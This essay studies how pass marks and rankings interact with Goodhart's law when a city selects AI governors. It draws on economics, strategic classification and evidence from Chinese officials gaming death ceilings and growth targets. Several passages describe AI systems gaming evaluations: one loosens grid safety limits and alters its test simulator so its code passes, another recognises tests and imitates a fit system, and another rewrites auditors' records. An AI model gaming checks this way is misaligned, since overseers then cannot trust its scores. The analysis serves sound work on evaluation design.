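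Infinite Goodhart requires error to depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the chosen candidate falls without limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so an auditor who checked only the mean and variance would miss the problem.

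Dependence between quality and error can reverse the usual rule that heavier tails do more harm. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, low quality goes with large errors, and a somewhat lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

These theorems describe the limit, but a city tests a finite number of systems. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated contests with up to 512 candidates. Quality never fell with normal errors, and it levelled off with Laplace errors (two exponential tails back to back). With heavy-tailed errors it rose and then fell, at all six levels of correlation tested. A better measure delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. When some candidates had noisier scores than others, the top scorer was, in the worst case, worse than a random pick.

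El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own simulation compared 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm. The measure used to score them underestimated how easily users became addicted to what they were shown, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

### How selective is it safe to be?

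From these results El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb. Selecting a smaller fraction than

α ≈ √(ρ⁻² − 1)

may do harm, where ρ is the correlation between measure and quality in the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.9 one should select no more narrowly than about the top 49%, and at 0.99 no more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

No realistic audit of AI governors would reach that last figure. Ranked promotion would be indefensible and most bars too strict if the rule held generally, but it assumes that error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and it comes from cases in which quality has an upper limit and the errors are small. The rule would allow no selection in the bell-curve example above, where the correlation is 0.71, although taking the best of 1,000 raised quality by 2.29 standard deviations. Even heavy-tailed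 errors may do no harm until selection is very strict if quality has a fairly heavy tail too. In one such case, the formula would put the limit near the top 1 in 256, but the decline began only around the top 1 in 4 million. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection remains useful while quality has the heavier tail and gets worse as the tail of the error grows relative to that of quality.

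The rule is best read as a warning about relying on correlation. A city that finds a correlation of 0.9 among ordinary systems still knows very little about the system that scored 96. Judging that system requires knowing how often huge errors occur, and ordinary systems provide almost no evidence on that.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about rules that accept anything above a threshold. They note that such a rule could describe a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable actions. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of what passes returns to the pool average as the threshold rises. If the independent error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. A very high bar therefore has the same weakness as a ranking, and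 the protection comes from keeping the bar low.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which automatically score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains. This suggests light-tailed errors, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality and think future reward models may have heavier tails. Nobody has comparable data for audits of AI governors. If an exploit can defeat an audit completely, the audit's errors are probably heavy-tailed, since the exploit greatly raises the scores of a few systems and doesn't change the rest.

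### Stopping before the measure fails

A pass mark resembles the older machine-learning idea of stopping training before a system gets too good at an imperfect measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial tasks such as crossing a grid without falling off a cliff. They trained agents on measures at varying distances from the true goal and increased the optimization in steps. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance rose and then fell.

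They explain the fall geometrically. All the ways an agent could behave form a solid with flat sides. At first the agent moves through the interior in the direction that raises the measure, and if the measure is roughly right, this raises true performance too. When the agent reaches a side, it has to slide along the surface. This still raises the measure, but the new direction may lead away from the true goal.

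Their stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the measure and the true goal. Training ends when the next step would raise the measure so little for its length that some goal within that angle would start to decline. This prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task, because training stopped even when the true goal would have kept improving. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the rule may give no protection. A city setting a pass mark has a similar problem, because it can't put the mark in the right place without knowing how wrong its measure could be.

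*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a result about agents far more capable than these. Its example is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent system would do little damage, because it could hardly get a change accepted.

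Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers put an impractically large amount of information into its objective. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which takes as its baseline the best performance available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes. The agent then pursues an imperfect objective, with a penalty for moving away from that uninformed behaviour, measured by the same KL divergence that measures selection in bits. However little information the designers put into the objective, some objective and some strength of optimization do better than the baseline. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there is nothing to gain by choosing among them.

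This supports the intuition behind a modest bar, which is that a little selection on a poor measure can be better than none, while a lot can be disastrous. But the theorem proves only that a suitable combination exists. It does not show how strong the selection should be, and a city's own measure may not be suitable. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the good it can do.

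### Several bars in a row

A series of mild bars can be severe. If half the pool passes each of five bars, and passing one has no bearing on passing another, only 3% get through all five. Each bar adds one bit of selection, for a total of five. Ten such bars make 10 bits, slightly more than taking the best of 1,000. Three stages of promotion that each pass 10% also make about 10 bits. At the other extreme, if all five bars test exactly the same thing, half the pool passes all of them, and the last four add nothing.

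Whether this extra selection finds better governors depends on whether the errors are new each time. Denrell and colleagues compared the two possibilities by repeatedly removing the worst performers. The skilled share of the survivors always rose when each candidate had a fresh error in every round, whatever the tail of the error distribution. When candidates kept their first error and the errors were long-tailed, the skilled share rose at first and then fell back towards its level in the pool. In their simulation, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

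The difference is large even with the very heavy-tailed errors of the earlier table. If candidates must pass five tests with fresh errors, each with a bar that half the original pool would pass, about 6% get through, and 95% of those are skilled. With a single bar that passes 10%, 57% of those that pass are skilled. If the errors carry over unchanged from test to test, 65% of those that pass all five are skilled, the same as with just one of the five tests.

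An exploit is an error that carries over from one audit to the next, so a series of similar audits can raise the share of exploiters among the systems that pass. To get fresh errors, the city would have to change what it tests and how, for example by using invoices from another department and different auditors.

### Retakes

Allowing repeated attempts weakens a bar even if the pass rate per attempt stays the same. An unfit system with a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A fit system with a 90% chance per attempt is almost certain to pass. If fit and unfit systems are equally common, 90% of those that pass on a single attempt are fit. With ten attempts each, the figure drops to about 61%.

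A developer can also make its attempts in private and report only the best. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models this for scientific benchmarks, where a researcher tries K variants and reports the highest score. Competition gives people a reason to increase K, and AI makes each attempt easier. In a promotion test with normal errors, the luckiest of ten attempts scores on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the unfit system in the example needs only 1.28 to pass.

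The city could raise the bar to make up for this. To bring the unfit system's chance of passing at least once in ten attempts back to 10%, it would have to cut that system's chance on each attempt to about 1%. The fit system's chance on a single attempt would then fall from 90% to 60%, so a developer that entered once and accepted the result would lose most. Averaging all ten scores works much better. If the bar stays where it was and the errors are independent, the unfit system's chance falls to about 1 in 40,000, and the fit system is almost certain to pass. But the city can average the scores only if it sees every attempt, including private ones.

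## Does a bar make candidates push less, or push hardest near it?

A developer that knows the promotion rule will spend money where an extra point most improves its system's chance of promotion. Under a bar, that is near the bar, and a system well above it gains little by scoring higher. In a contest between evenly matched systems, an extra point helps just as much when both score high as when both score low.

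### What one more point is worth

Suppose a system would score μ points on average, but luck moves each result up or down, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The developer can raise μ through honest work or through an exploit, at a cost of C(μ). If promotion is worth W to the developer, its expected gain is

W × (chance of passing) − C(μ).

An extra point changes the result only if the system would otherwise have fallen short by less than a point. The chance of that is roughly f(b), the probability density of the system's score at the bar b. The developer keeps adding points until the next one costs as much as it brings in:

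C′(μ) = W × f(b).

Here f(b) is the incentive pressure, and multiplying by W turns it into money.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, derived the matching formula for two workers competing for a prize. The worker with the higher output wins, so only the gap between them counts. If the two are equally good and each takes the other's effort as given, both stop at

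C′(μ) = W × g(0),

where W is now the winner's prize minus the loser's, and g(0) is the density, at zero, of the difference in their luck. That difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, so g(0) = 1/(2σ√π).

The table shows how much one more point of score raises the chance of promotion, in percentage points. The increase is the same for a system below the bar as for one the same distance above it.

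| Average score | Bar, luck of 10 points | Bar, luck of 2 points | Equal rival, luck of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bar | 4.0 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 5 above | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 above | 2.4 | under 0.001 | 2.8 |
| 20 above | 0.5 | under 0.001 | 2.8 |
| 30 above | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 2.8 |

The last column never falls because the rival improves too, which keeps the two level. With luck of 10 points, a candidate has more incentive to push under a bar than against an equal rival when its score is within about 8 points of the pass mark, and less at any other score.

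If promotion is worth $10 million and each point costs $200,000, a developer facing the bar stops about 12 points above it, with an 88% chance of passing. A developer that starts more than about 32 points below the bar doesn't try, because reaching that level would cost more than the improved chance of passing is worth. In the contest, a point is worth $282,000 to each developer at any level, so both keep improving until a point costs that much. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as before they spent anything.

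A more accurate test makes the cliff steeper. With luck of only 2 points, one more point at the bar adds 20 percentage points, so the city's better audit gives a borderline developer five times as much reason to find that point by any means available. But the cliff is also narrower, and the same developer would now stop about 4 points above the bar. (Accuracy sharpens the contest as well, from 2.8 to 14.)

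The contest creates less pressure when one side is far ahead. Against a rival that is 30 points behind and can't respond, one more point adds only 0.3. Lazear and Rosen point out that a fixed standard can produce the same effort as a rival if the employer chooses the prize and the standard to match. The pressure a bar creates depends on where the candidates are relative to it. A bar in the middle of the field puts strong pressure on nearly all of them. If most systems clear the bar by 30 points, it puts almost no pressure on them, but it also rules out few candidates.

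### Steps, slopes and deadlines

A candidate gets nothing just below a bar and everything just above it. Economists once thought that this kind of step might be nearly ideal. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a result by James Mirrlees in which a contract with a fixed wage above a cutoff and a harsh enough penalty below it comes as close as one likes to the best possible contract. In that model, the worker chooses an effort level once and then waits for the result.

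Real workers can watch their total build up and adjust their effort. Holmström's example is a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the target is out of reach near the end of the month, or if she has already met it, she has a reason to hold back sales for the next month. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, notes that such a bonus gives no incentive once the worker has reached the target, and he cites studies of bonus plans and sales quotas that fit this prediction.

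The same could happen if a system had to average 75 over a year of monthly audits. A system that averages 85 for the first nine months needs only 45 in each of the last three. One that has averaged 65 would need 105 out of 100, so it can no longer pass. Only a system near the bar has a reason to care about every invoice until December. Similarly, a Chinese official whose promotion depends on keeping deaths under a ceiling has most reason to care about the death that would exceed it.

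A linear reward avoids this. If every point adds $1,000 to a system's spending limit, a point in March is worth the same as one in December, regardless of earlier results. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Holmström and Milgrom proved that linear pay is optimal for a worker who adjusts effort over time, under particular assumptions about luck and attitudes to risk. Part of their explanation is that a worker with many options can exploit complicated rules. Gibbons considers their assumptions quite strong and values the model more as a warning about gaming.

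But under a linear reward, the system that scored 96 would get more authority than the one that scored 83, which is what the bar was meant to prevent. Linear pay also doesn't fix a bad measure. In another of Holmström's models, a worker can raise measured output through real work or through manipulation, and raising the pay for measured output produces more of both. He connects this with Wells Fargo, where managers under tight sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. His remedy is a weaker reward, which for the city might mean adding $100 per point instead of $1,000.

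### Gambles, sabotage and shared exploits

A developer can also change how much its system's score depends on luck. If the bar is 75, a system that averages 65 passes 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 10 points and 31% of the time with 20. It therefore benefits from making bold revenue forecasts that will turn out either very right or very wrong. A system that averages 85 has the opposite incentive, because doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 would cut its chance of passing from 84% to 69%.

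This favours the bar over a ranking of several candidates, because a bar rewards gambling only among systems that would probably fail. When five equally good systems are ranked for one post, any of them can raise its chance from 20% to 31% by doubling the effect of luck on its score while the others stay the same. All five therefore have a reason to gamble. Lazear and Rosen's model omits this because its workers can't choose how much risk to take. Gibbons cites two studies of mutual funds in which investors rewarded top results much more than they punished poor ones, which led supposedly conservative funds to take more risk.

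Promotion can also distort which tasks employees choose. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery*, by Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2022), studies employees who choose between a safe task that reveals nothing about their talent and a risky one that does. When promotion depends on performance, employees may pick the task that makes them look talented instead of the one they would do best. One tool they consider is making promotion depend less on performance.

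Sabotage can help a developer win a contest because only the gap between scores matters. Taking a point off an equal rival raises a developer's chance of winning as much as gaining a point does, by 2.8 percentage points in the example, so a developer might challenge its rival's decisions just to make the auditors find more errors. Holmström, citing Lazear, warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead to collusion. Two developers could agree to spend nothing, and each would still have a 50% chance of winning. Under a bar with a post for everyone who passes, a developer gains nothing from another's failure, so it has no reason to sabotage a rival or collude with one.

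The same lack of rivalry means that a developer facing a bar can share an exploit without lowering its own chance of passing, and gains nothing by reporting one. In the two-way contest, a developer that gives its rival a 10-point exploit cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 24%, and it has a reason to report any exploit the rival is using. Borrowers trying to reach a lender's standard are in a similar position to developers facing a bar, and they share a lot of advice. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, mention a search that suggested over 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

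Exploits may therefore spread further through the pool under a bar, which weakens the protection that a random draw offers.

### Raising the bar to allow for faking

If candidates will inflate their scores, the city could set the bar higher to compensate. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a jury publishes its rule, and a contestant then alters its own features only if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort required. For example, if a school admits children partly by the number of books in their home, parents can fill an attic with unread books. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that a candidate who manipulates moves exactly to the threshold, because going further takes more money or effort and gains nothing.

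Suppose the city wants systems with a true score of at least 75, and every developer is willing to fake up to 12 points. The city sets the bar at 87. The developer of a system with a true score of 75 can fake 12 points and pass, but the developer of one with a true score of 74 would need to fake 13 and gives up, so in this ideal case the city promotes exactly the systems it wants.

Raising the bar doesn't work if developers differ in how much they will fake. An honest developer whose system deserves 80 points now fails, while one that can fake 25 points passes with a system that deserves 62. The higher bar starts to select for skill at faking, which is a bad trait in a system that will handle public money.

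Hardt and colleagues' method also requires knowing the cost of faking. They found an efficient way to set the threshold when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that the cost of a move is a value set by the new profile minus one set by the old. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the separable form as unrealistic, because it implies that between any two profiles, a move in at least one direction costs nothing. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method still beat a standard classifier, even when the assumed costs were wrong and there was only a little gaming.

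### Giving less weight to evidence that is easy to fake

The city could rely less on the parts of the score that developers can manipulate, instead of moving the bar. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker should give such data less weight than seems right once the results are in.

In their example, a decision-maker who ignores gaming gives the data a weight of 1. People respond by gaming, which makes the data less informative, so the decision-maker lowers the weight. People adjust again, and the process settles at 0.7, where the weight matches how informative the data now is. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6. Moving slightly below 0.7 wastes almost no information, because 0.7 was the best weight for the data as it was, but it reduces gaming and so improves the data.

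Keeping the weight at 0.6 is difficult because the data then becomes good enough to justify a weight of 0.75. If the city raises the weight, the gaming returns. A bank would lose out to its competitors if it alone ignored useful data, and a city that competes for good AI systems may have the same problem.

Dropping all the manipulable evidence can discard too much useful information. In a toy example from *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020), an ordinary classifier's error rate rose from 10% to 36% once people adapted to it. Leaving out the features people could change reduced the error rate only to 35%. A rule designed to resist manipulation reduced it to 24%, and one designed to encourage real improvement reduced it to 21%.

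Björkegren and colleagues tested a related idea on 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for instance, having a high income. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits and learned which were easy to fake. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and average call length was easier to manipulate than variation in call length. They then built a rule that accounted for how easily each habit could be faked. Telling people how a rule worked reduced accuracy by about 23% for standard methods, but by only about 8% for the new rule.

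This is the best evidence here that a designer can make a measure more robust by estimating how hard it is to fake. The city could do something similar by paying testers to inflate each part of the audit score, then relying less on the parts that are easy to inflate. Those estimates might not stay accurate, though, because a developer that finds an exploit can copy it into every later model with almost no effort, whereas a Kenyan phone user has to send every extra text.

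### Tests that pass some unfit candidates on purpose

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, look for the best test when candidates can secretly falsify its inputs. Their main example is emissions testing, where car makers used software that cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The best test has a bar above the true standard, and it may approve some unfit candidates at random so that they don't cheat.

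Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, the real standard is 75, and every developer values a guaranteed pass at 1. If each faked point reduces a developer's gain by 0.05, the city can set the bar at 95. Developers whose systems truly score 75 or more will fake any points they need to reach it. The rest would have to fake more than 20 points, which would lose them more than a pass is worth.

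If faking each point uses up only 0.02 of a pass's value, even a bar at 100 fails to deter faking. A system with a true score of 51 would give up 0.98 of that value for a certain pass, so practically every system would fake its way up and half of those passing would be unfit. The city can do better by also passing lower scores at random, setting each score's chance of passing to the share of a pass's value left after faking from that score to 100. A score of 74 then passes 48% of the time and a score of 60 passes 20%. Unfit systems gain nothing by faking, and on average a quarter of them pass. If the fit systems all fake their way to 100, only a fifth of those passing are unfit.

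That result assumes that, among systems below 100, the fit ones fake and the unfit ones don't, even though all of them do equally well either way. As faking gets easier, the best test may also have to reject some fit candidates. If faking takes no effort, the city learns nothing from a test of this kind unless the test can detect the faking itself.

Testing over a longer period has limits too. In Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, an employer keeps someone on probation and chooses how hard to test them. A good worker always works hard, while a bad one can imitate a good one at a cost. A very informative test defeats itself, because it makes imitation worthwhile, and then both kinds of worker look the same. To stop that, the test has to satisfy

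p × (H − V) + r × (V − F) ≤ c,

where p is the rate at which hard work produces a pass, r is the rate at which slacking produces a failure, and c is the cost of imitation. H, F and V are what the bad worker gets from being hired, from being fired, and from its present position.

If promotion is worth $10 million, dismissal is worth nothing, an unfit system's present position is worth $8 million and imitating a fit system costs $100,000 a month, a test that produces only passes can give a fit system about a 5% chance of passing each month, or an average wait of 20 months. Once probation begins in this model, the employer eventually hires only good workers and fires only bad ones, but the delay is expensive. If imitation costs little and probation costs a lot, the employer does better to decide at once without testing. An AI system that can recognize a test may be able to imitate a fit one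 with very little effort.

### Hidden, random and gradual bars

If developers push hardest at the bar, the city might hide where it is. Suppose a developer knows only that the bar is around 75, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck varies the developer's score with the same standard deviation. One more point at 75 then raises the chance of passing by 2.8 percentage points, instead of 4.0 with a known bar. At 105, one more point raises it by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.04. The peak of 2.8 is the same as in the contest because a candidate there also has to beat a score it doesn't know.

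Hiding the bar spreads the pressure over more scores without reducing the total. If the chance of passing rises from 0% at the lowest score to 100% at the highest, the gains from each extra point must add up to 100 percentage points, so less pressure near the bar means more elsewhere. The city can reduce the total only by making promotion worth less, or by narrowing the gap in chances between high and low scores, as Perez-Richet and Skreta's random approvals do.

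Secrecy can also backfire. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which publishing it is better. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models candidates who guess the current rule from a weighted average of earlier ones. If each earlier rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be about ten times as high as with a published rule. Candidates aim at the old rules, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn who is qualified. The Kenyan experiment suggests that secrecy still helps while it lasts, since disclosure made even the robust rule less accurate.

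A published bar also gives candidates information. *Advising with Threshold Tests* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) models an adviser who knows how hard a project is and sets a pass mark before the candidate decides how much effort to put in. The best pass mark is higher for harder projects, so a candidate who understands this can infer from a high bar that the work will be hard.

Another option is to choose one of several tests at random after developers have submitted their systems. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. The mixture is better if the best single rule makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that candidates can't fully game at once. For the city, these might be an audit of invoices and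 an audit of contracts, if an exploit for one lowers the score on the other. Choosing at random doesn't help if the same exploit beats both.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, find that the most efficient result requires accepting some candidates at random, once the effort spent on faking is counted. But this isn't stable, because the institution can do better by dropping the randomness after candidates have adapted to it. They suggest making the signals noisier instead. In the city's case, that would make the chance of passing rise gradually around the bar rather than jump at it, but it would also lead to more wrong decisions.

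A gradual bar doesn't need secrecy. The city could give no spending authority at 55 points, full authority at 95, and 2.5% more for each point in between. This lowers the peak pressure from 4.0 to 2.4 with luck of 10 points, and from 20 to 2.5 with luck of 2 points, so gradual authority helps most when the test is accurate. *Test Design Under Falsification*, an earlier version of Perez and Skreta's paper, proposed a test with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades, in which faking makes the grades less informative. This test gives the decision-maker at least half the value of full information. A spending limit is easy to raise gradually, but a system either has the power to sign a bridge contract or doesn't.

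### A candidate that still maximizes

Shao and colleagues assume, as is usual in this field, that candidates try to make their chance of a positive result as high as possible. If luck plays any part, that chance never reaches 100%. With luck of 10 points, a system 20 points above the bar passes 97.7% of the time, one 30 points above it 99.87%, and one 40 points above it 99.997%. The developer in the earlier example stopped 12 points above the bar only because each further point cost $200,000.

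An exploit can remove that cost. If a system could rewrite the auditors' records, doing so would be the surest way to pass, so a developer or training process aimed only at passing would favour it, however low the bar. Even if the city is satisfied with 75, a candidate may still maximize its chance of reaching that score.

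## What did Chinese officials do when promotion depended on a ceiling or a ranking?

Chinese officials are the closest human parallel to competing AI governors, because they were already governing and their superiors used both pass marks and rankings. Exceeding a fixed ceiling on accidental deaths hurt a provincial official's chances of promotion. Many economists say officials also competed with one another over economic growth.

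### A ceiling on deaths

In February 2004, after a run of severe and well-publicized accidents, China's work-safety regulator gave each province annual ceilings on accidental deaths. The ceilings were meant to cut such deaths by 2.5% that year and further in later years. Provinces had to report their deaths every quarter, and the regulator released the figures and the ceilings for publication in the *People's Daily*.

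Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, collected these figures for 2005 to 2012. They used eight categories: all accidental deaths, agriculture, coal mining, fire, roads, railways, other industry and commerce, and severe accidents (those that killed three or more people). For each province, category and year, they divided the reported deaths by the ceiling. A ratio of 0.95 means the province finished 5% under its ceiling, and a ratio above 1 means it failed.

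The policy worked very well on paper, with reported deaths falling by about 45% between 2005 and 2012 and an average ratio of 0.94 for all accidental deaths. But the figures were suspiciously low from the start. The 98,738 road deaths reported for 2005 come to about 7.6 per 100,000 people, half the American rate. The reported rate of workplace deaths was almost the same as in the United States, a much richer country.

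Officials had several ways to lower the count without making anyone safer. A death counted as a road death if the victim died within seven days of the accident and as a natural death after that, so officials near their ceiling had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. At workplaces, the argument was over which deaths to include. In 2007 the regulator had to issue a note explaining that accidents at unlicensed firms counted too, but the note had no legal force.

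### Looking for a break at the bar

If nobody adjusts results to fit a bar, the number of results should change smoothly across it. With a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, a total of 1,005 should be about as common as a total of 995. Bunching is an unusually large number of results just on the passing side.

Fisman and Wang tested for a break at the ceiling with a method developed by the economist Justin McCrary. It sorts the ratios into narrow bands, fits a line to the counts on each side of the ceiling, and checks whether the two lines meet at 1. For all accidental deaths combined, the number of cases dropped sharply at the ceiling, and the gap between the lines was more than four times its standard error. All eight categories had a significant break. The break was smallest for fires and severe accidents, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

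Deaths up to the end of September showed a similar break at 75% of the annual ceiling only in coal mining, and even there the break at the full ceiling was sharper. In the other categories, the bunching appeared only in the last quarter, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

This shows that officials responded to the ceiling, but not that they lied. An official near the limit could close a dangerous mine for December and keep the actual number of deaths just below it. Fisman and Wang think manipulation is the easiest explanation for such sharp breaks, but they cannot rule out real improvement as well, because they had no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending. Some provinces may have prevented many deaths and then hidden the last few. The 45% fall is therefore an unknown mixture of safer workplaces and manipulated figures. They add that the central government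 may not have minded the manipulation if it wanted to reduce public discontent.

Many provinces passed the pressure down to local officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made promotion depend on meeting local ceilings. Guangdong introduced the first in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by June 2015. In provinces that adopted such a rule during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19%, although the evidence is statistically weak. Results hardly changed in provinces that stayed under their ceilings. The added incentive seems to have worked mainly at the ceiling, where the incentive formula places it. It may also have made collusion easier, since local and provincial officials now wanted the same numbers.

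### Tightening the bar after a good year

If officials could alter the figures, they may still have had reasons to stop just under the ceiling instead of reporting very few deaths. Large falsifications may be harder to carry out or more likely to attract an audit. Another possible reason is the ratchet effect, in which a good result this year leads to a stricter target next year.

The death ceilings worked like a ratchet. Fisman and Wang found that a new ceiling depended heavily on the previous year's deaths and hardly at all on the previous year's ceiling. They estimate that a province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling about 5.5% lower the next year. This gives officials a reason to cut reported deaths by less than they could. A province that could cut its deaths to 800 under a ceiling of 1,000 might prefer to report 950 and keep an easier target.

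Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials inflated deaths for this reason. If they had, large falls in reported deaths should have become rarer after 2004, but falls of more than about 10% were as common as before. The test covers only one category, other industry and commerce, because no earlier figures were available for the rest. If a city plans to raise its bar as AI systems improve, a developer might hold back a system's score to keep the next bar low. The finding is still mildly reassuring about this risk, because Chinese officials had a similar reason to inflate deaths and apparently did not.

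Growth targets have a ratchet too, and its damage is easier to see. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that local governments raised their targets quickly in booms and lowered them slowly in slowdowns. Each level of government also tended to set a higher target than the level above it, both to leave a margin for falling short and to push subordinates harder. If the national target was 6%, a province might choose 7% and its cities 8%. As a result, when growth slowed after 2010, many cities had targets they could not reach without help.

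Officials whose cities were falling short of their targets borrowed to close the gap. After 2010, each percentage point by which a city missed its target was associated with extra local government debt equal to 0.76% of its GDP. Chang and colleagues estimate that these shortfalls added 14% of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019. They consider this estimate conservative because it excludes what cities borrowed when they met their targets.

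### Did growth really decide promotions?

The argument that Chinese officials competed for promotion on economic growth began with Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*. They studied top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's whole term mattered more than growth in a single year.

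Several later studies have questioned whether this contest existed, though many economists had come to treat it as fact. *Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* (2015) reports that Ran Tao and colleagues re-estimated the relationship between growth and promotion for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002 and found no tournament. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, extended the period to 1978–2020. They found that growth did not improve provincial leaders' chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. They add that work achievement is only one of five parts of an official's assessment, that the final rating depends on the opinions of colleagues and superiors, and that no formal rule connects the rating to promotion.

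In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) found no relationship between economic growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces. He re-examined the main studies that had reported one and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the method. He leaves open whether growth matters for county leaders.

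Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2013) take a middle position in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*. They found that growth predicted promotion among provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, and more strongly for those who had worked with top politicians.

Researchers may also have been looking for a ranking when superiors were partly using a pass mark. Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, followed more than 1,600 city party secretaries and compared each city's growth with its own target. On average, secretaries who missed the target had less than a 5% chance of promotion, while those who met it had more than a 10% chance. The chance jumped at the target itself. This could explain some of the disagreement, since a city can grow quickly and still miss an ambitious target. But the comparison that shows the jump does not adjust for other differences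 between officials. Chen notes that superiors may send people they already intend to promote to cities that are doing well.

The growth contest is therefore a doubtful example of a pure ranking. It can still show how officials behave under pressure, because they act on what they think their superiors reward, even if that belief is wrong.

### Growth that stops just above the target

In *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for bunching around the targets in growth figures from 2002 to 2015. Prefectures just met or beat their targets in 171 cases and just missed them in 36. For provinces, the numbers were 39 and 11. If near misses by prefectures would otherwise have been as common as narrow successes, roughly 70 of the 171 successes would have been misses without some kind of adjustment.

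Chen estimated the excess for cities in another way, which has become standard in economics.

1. Sort the cases into narrow bands by the gap between actual and target growth.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the target.
3. Read off from the curve how many cases those bands would have held if nobody cared about the target.
4. Compare this with the actual number.

Chen found 56% more cases at the target than the curve predicted, or 156 for every 100 the curve predicted. In a slightly wider band around the target, the excess was 103%. Targets are usually round numbers, and growth figures may cluster on round numbers for innocent reasons, but adjusting for this barely changed Chen's estimates.

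Some officials falsified economic figures. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had inflated its fiscal revenue and GDP by more than 20% between 2011 and 2014. Tianjin's Binhai New Area cut its reported GDP from over 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. In Henglan, Guangdong, the local government reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan, but auditors found 2.22 billion, according to Ni and Jiang's *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (2024).

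But much of the bunching seems to come from real activity. Chen matched firms' accounts with their energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake. In cities that just met their targets, all three jumped together, and Chen concludes that over 80% of the effect on firms was real. Local governments also keep infrastructure projects in reserve, to start mid-year if growth falls behind. Part of a project's value counts towards GDP while still under construction, so the figures improve quickly.

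Real activity can still be wasteful. Some of the extra output Chen found went into unsold stock, and a road that a city builds to reach 8% may carry little traffic. An auditor looking for false entries would not detect either kind of waste.

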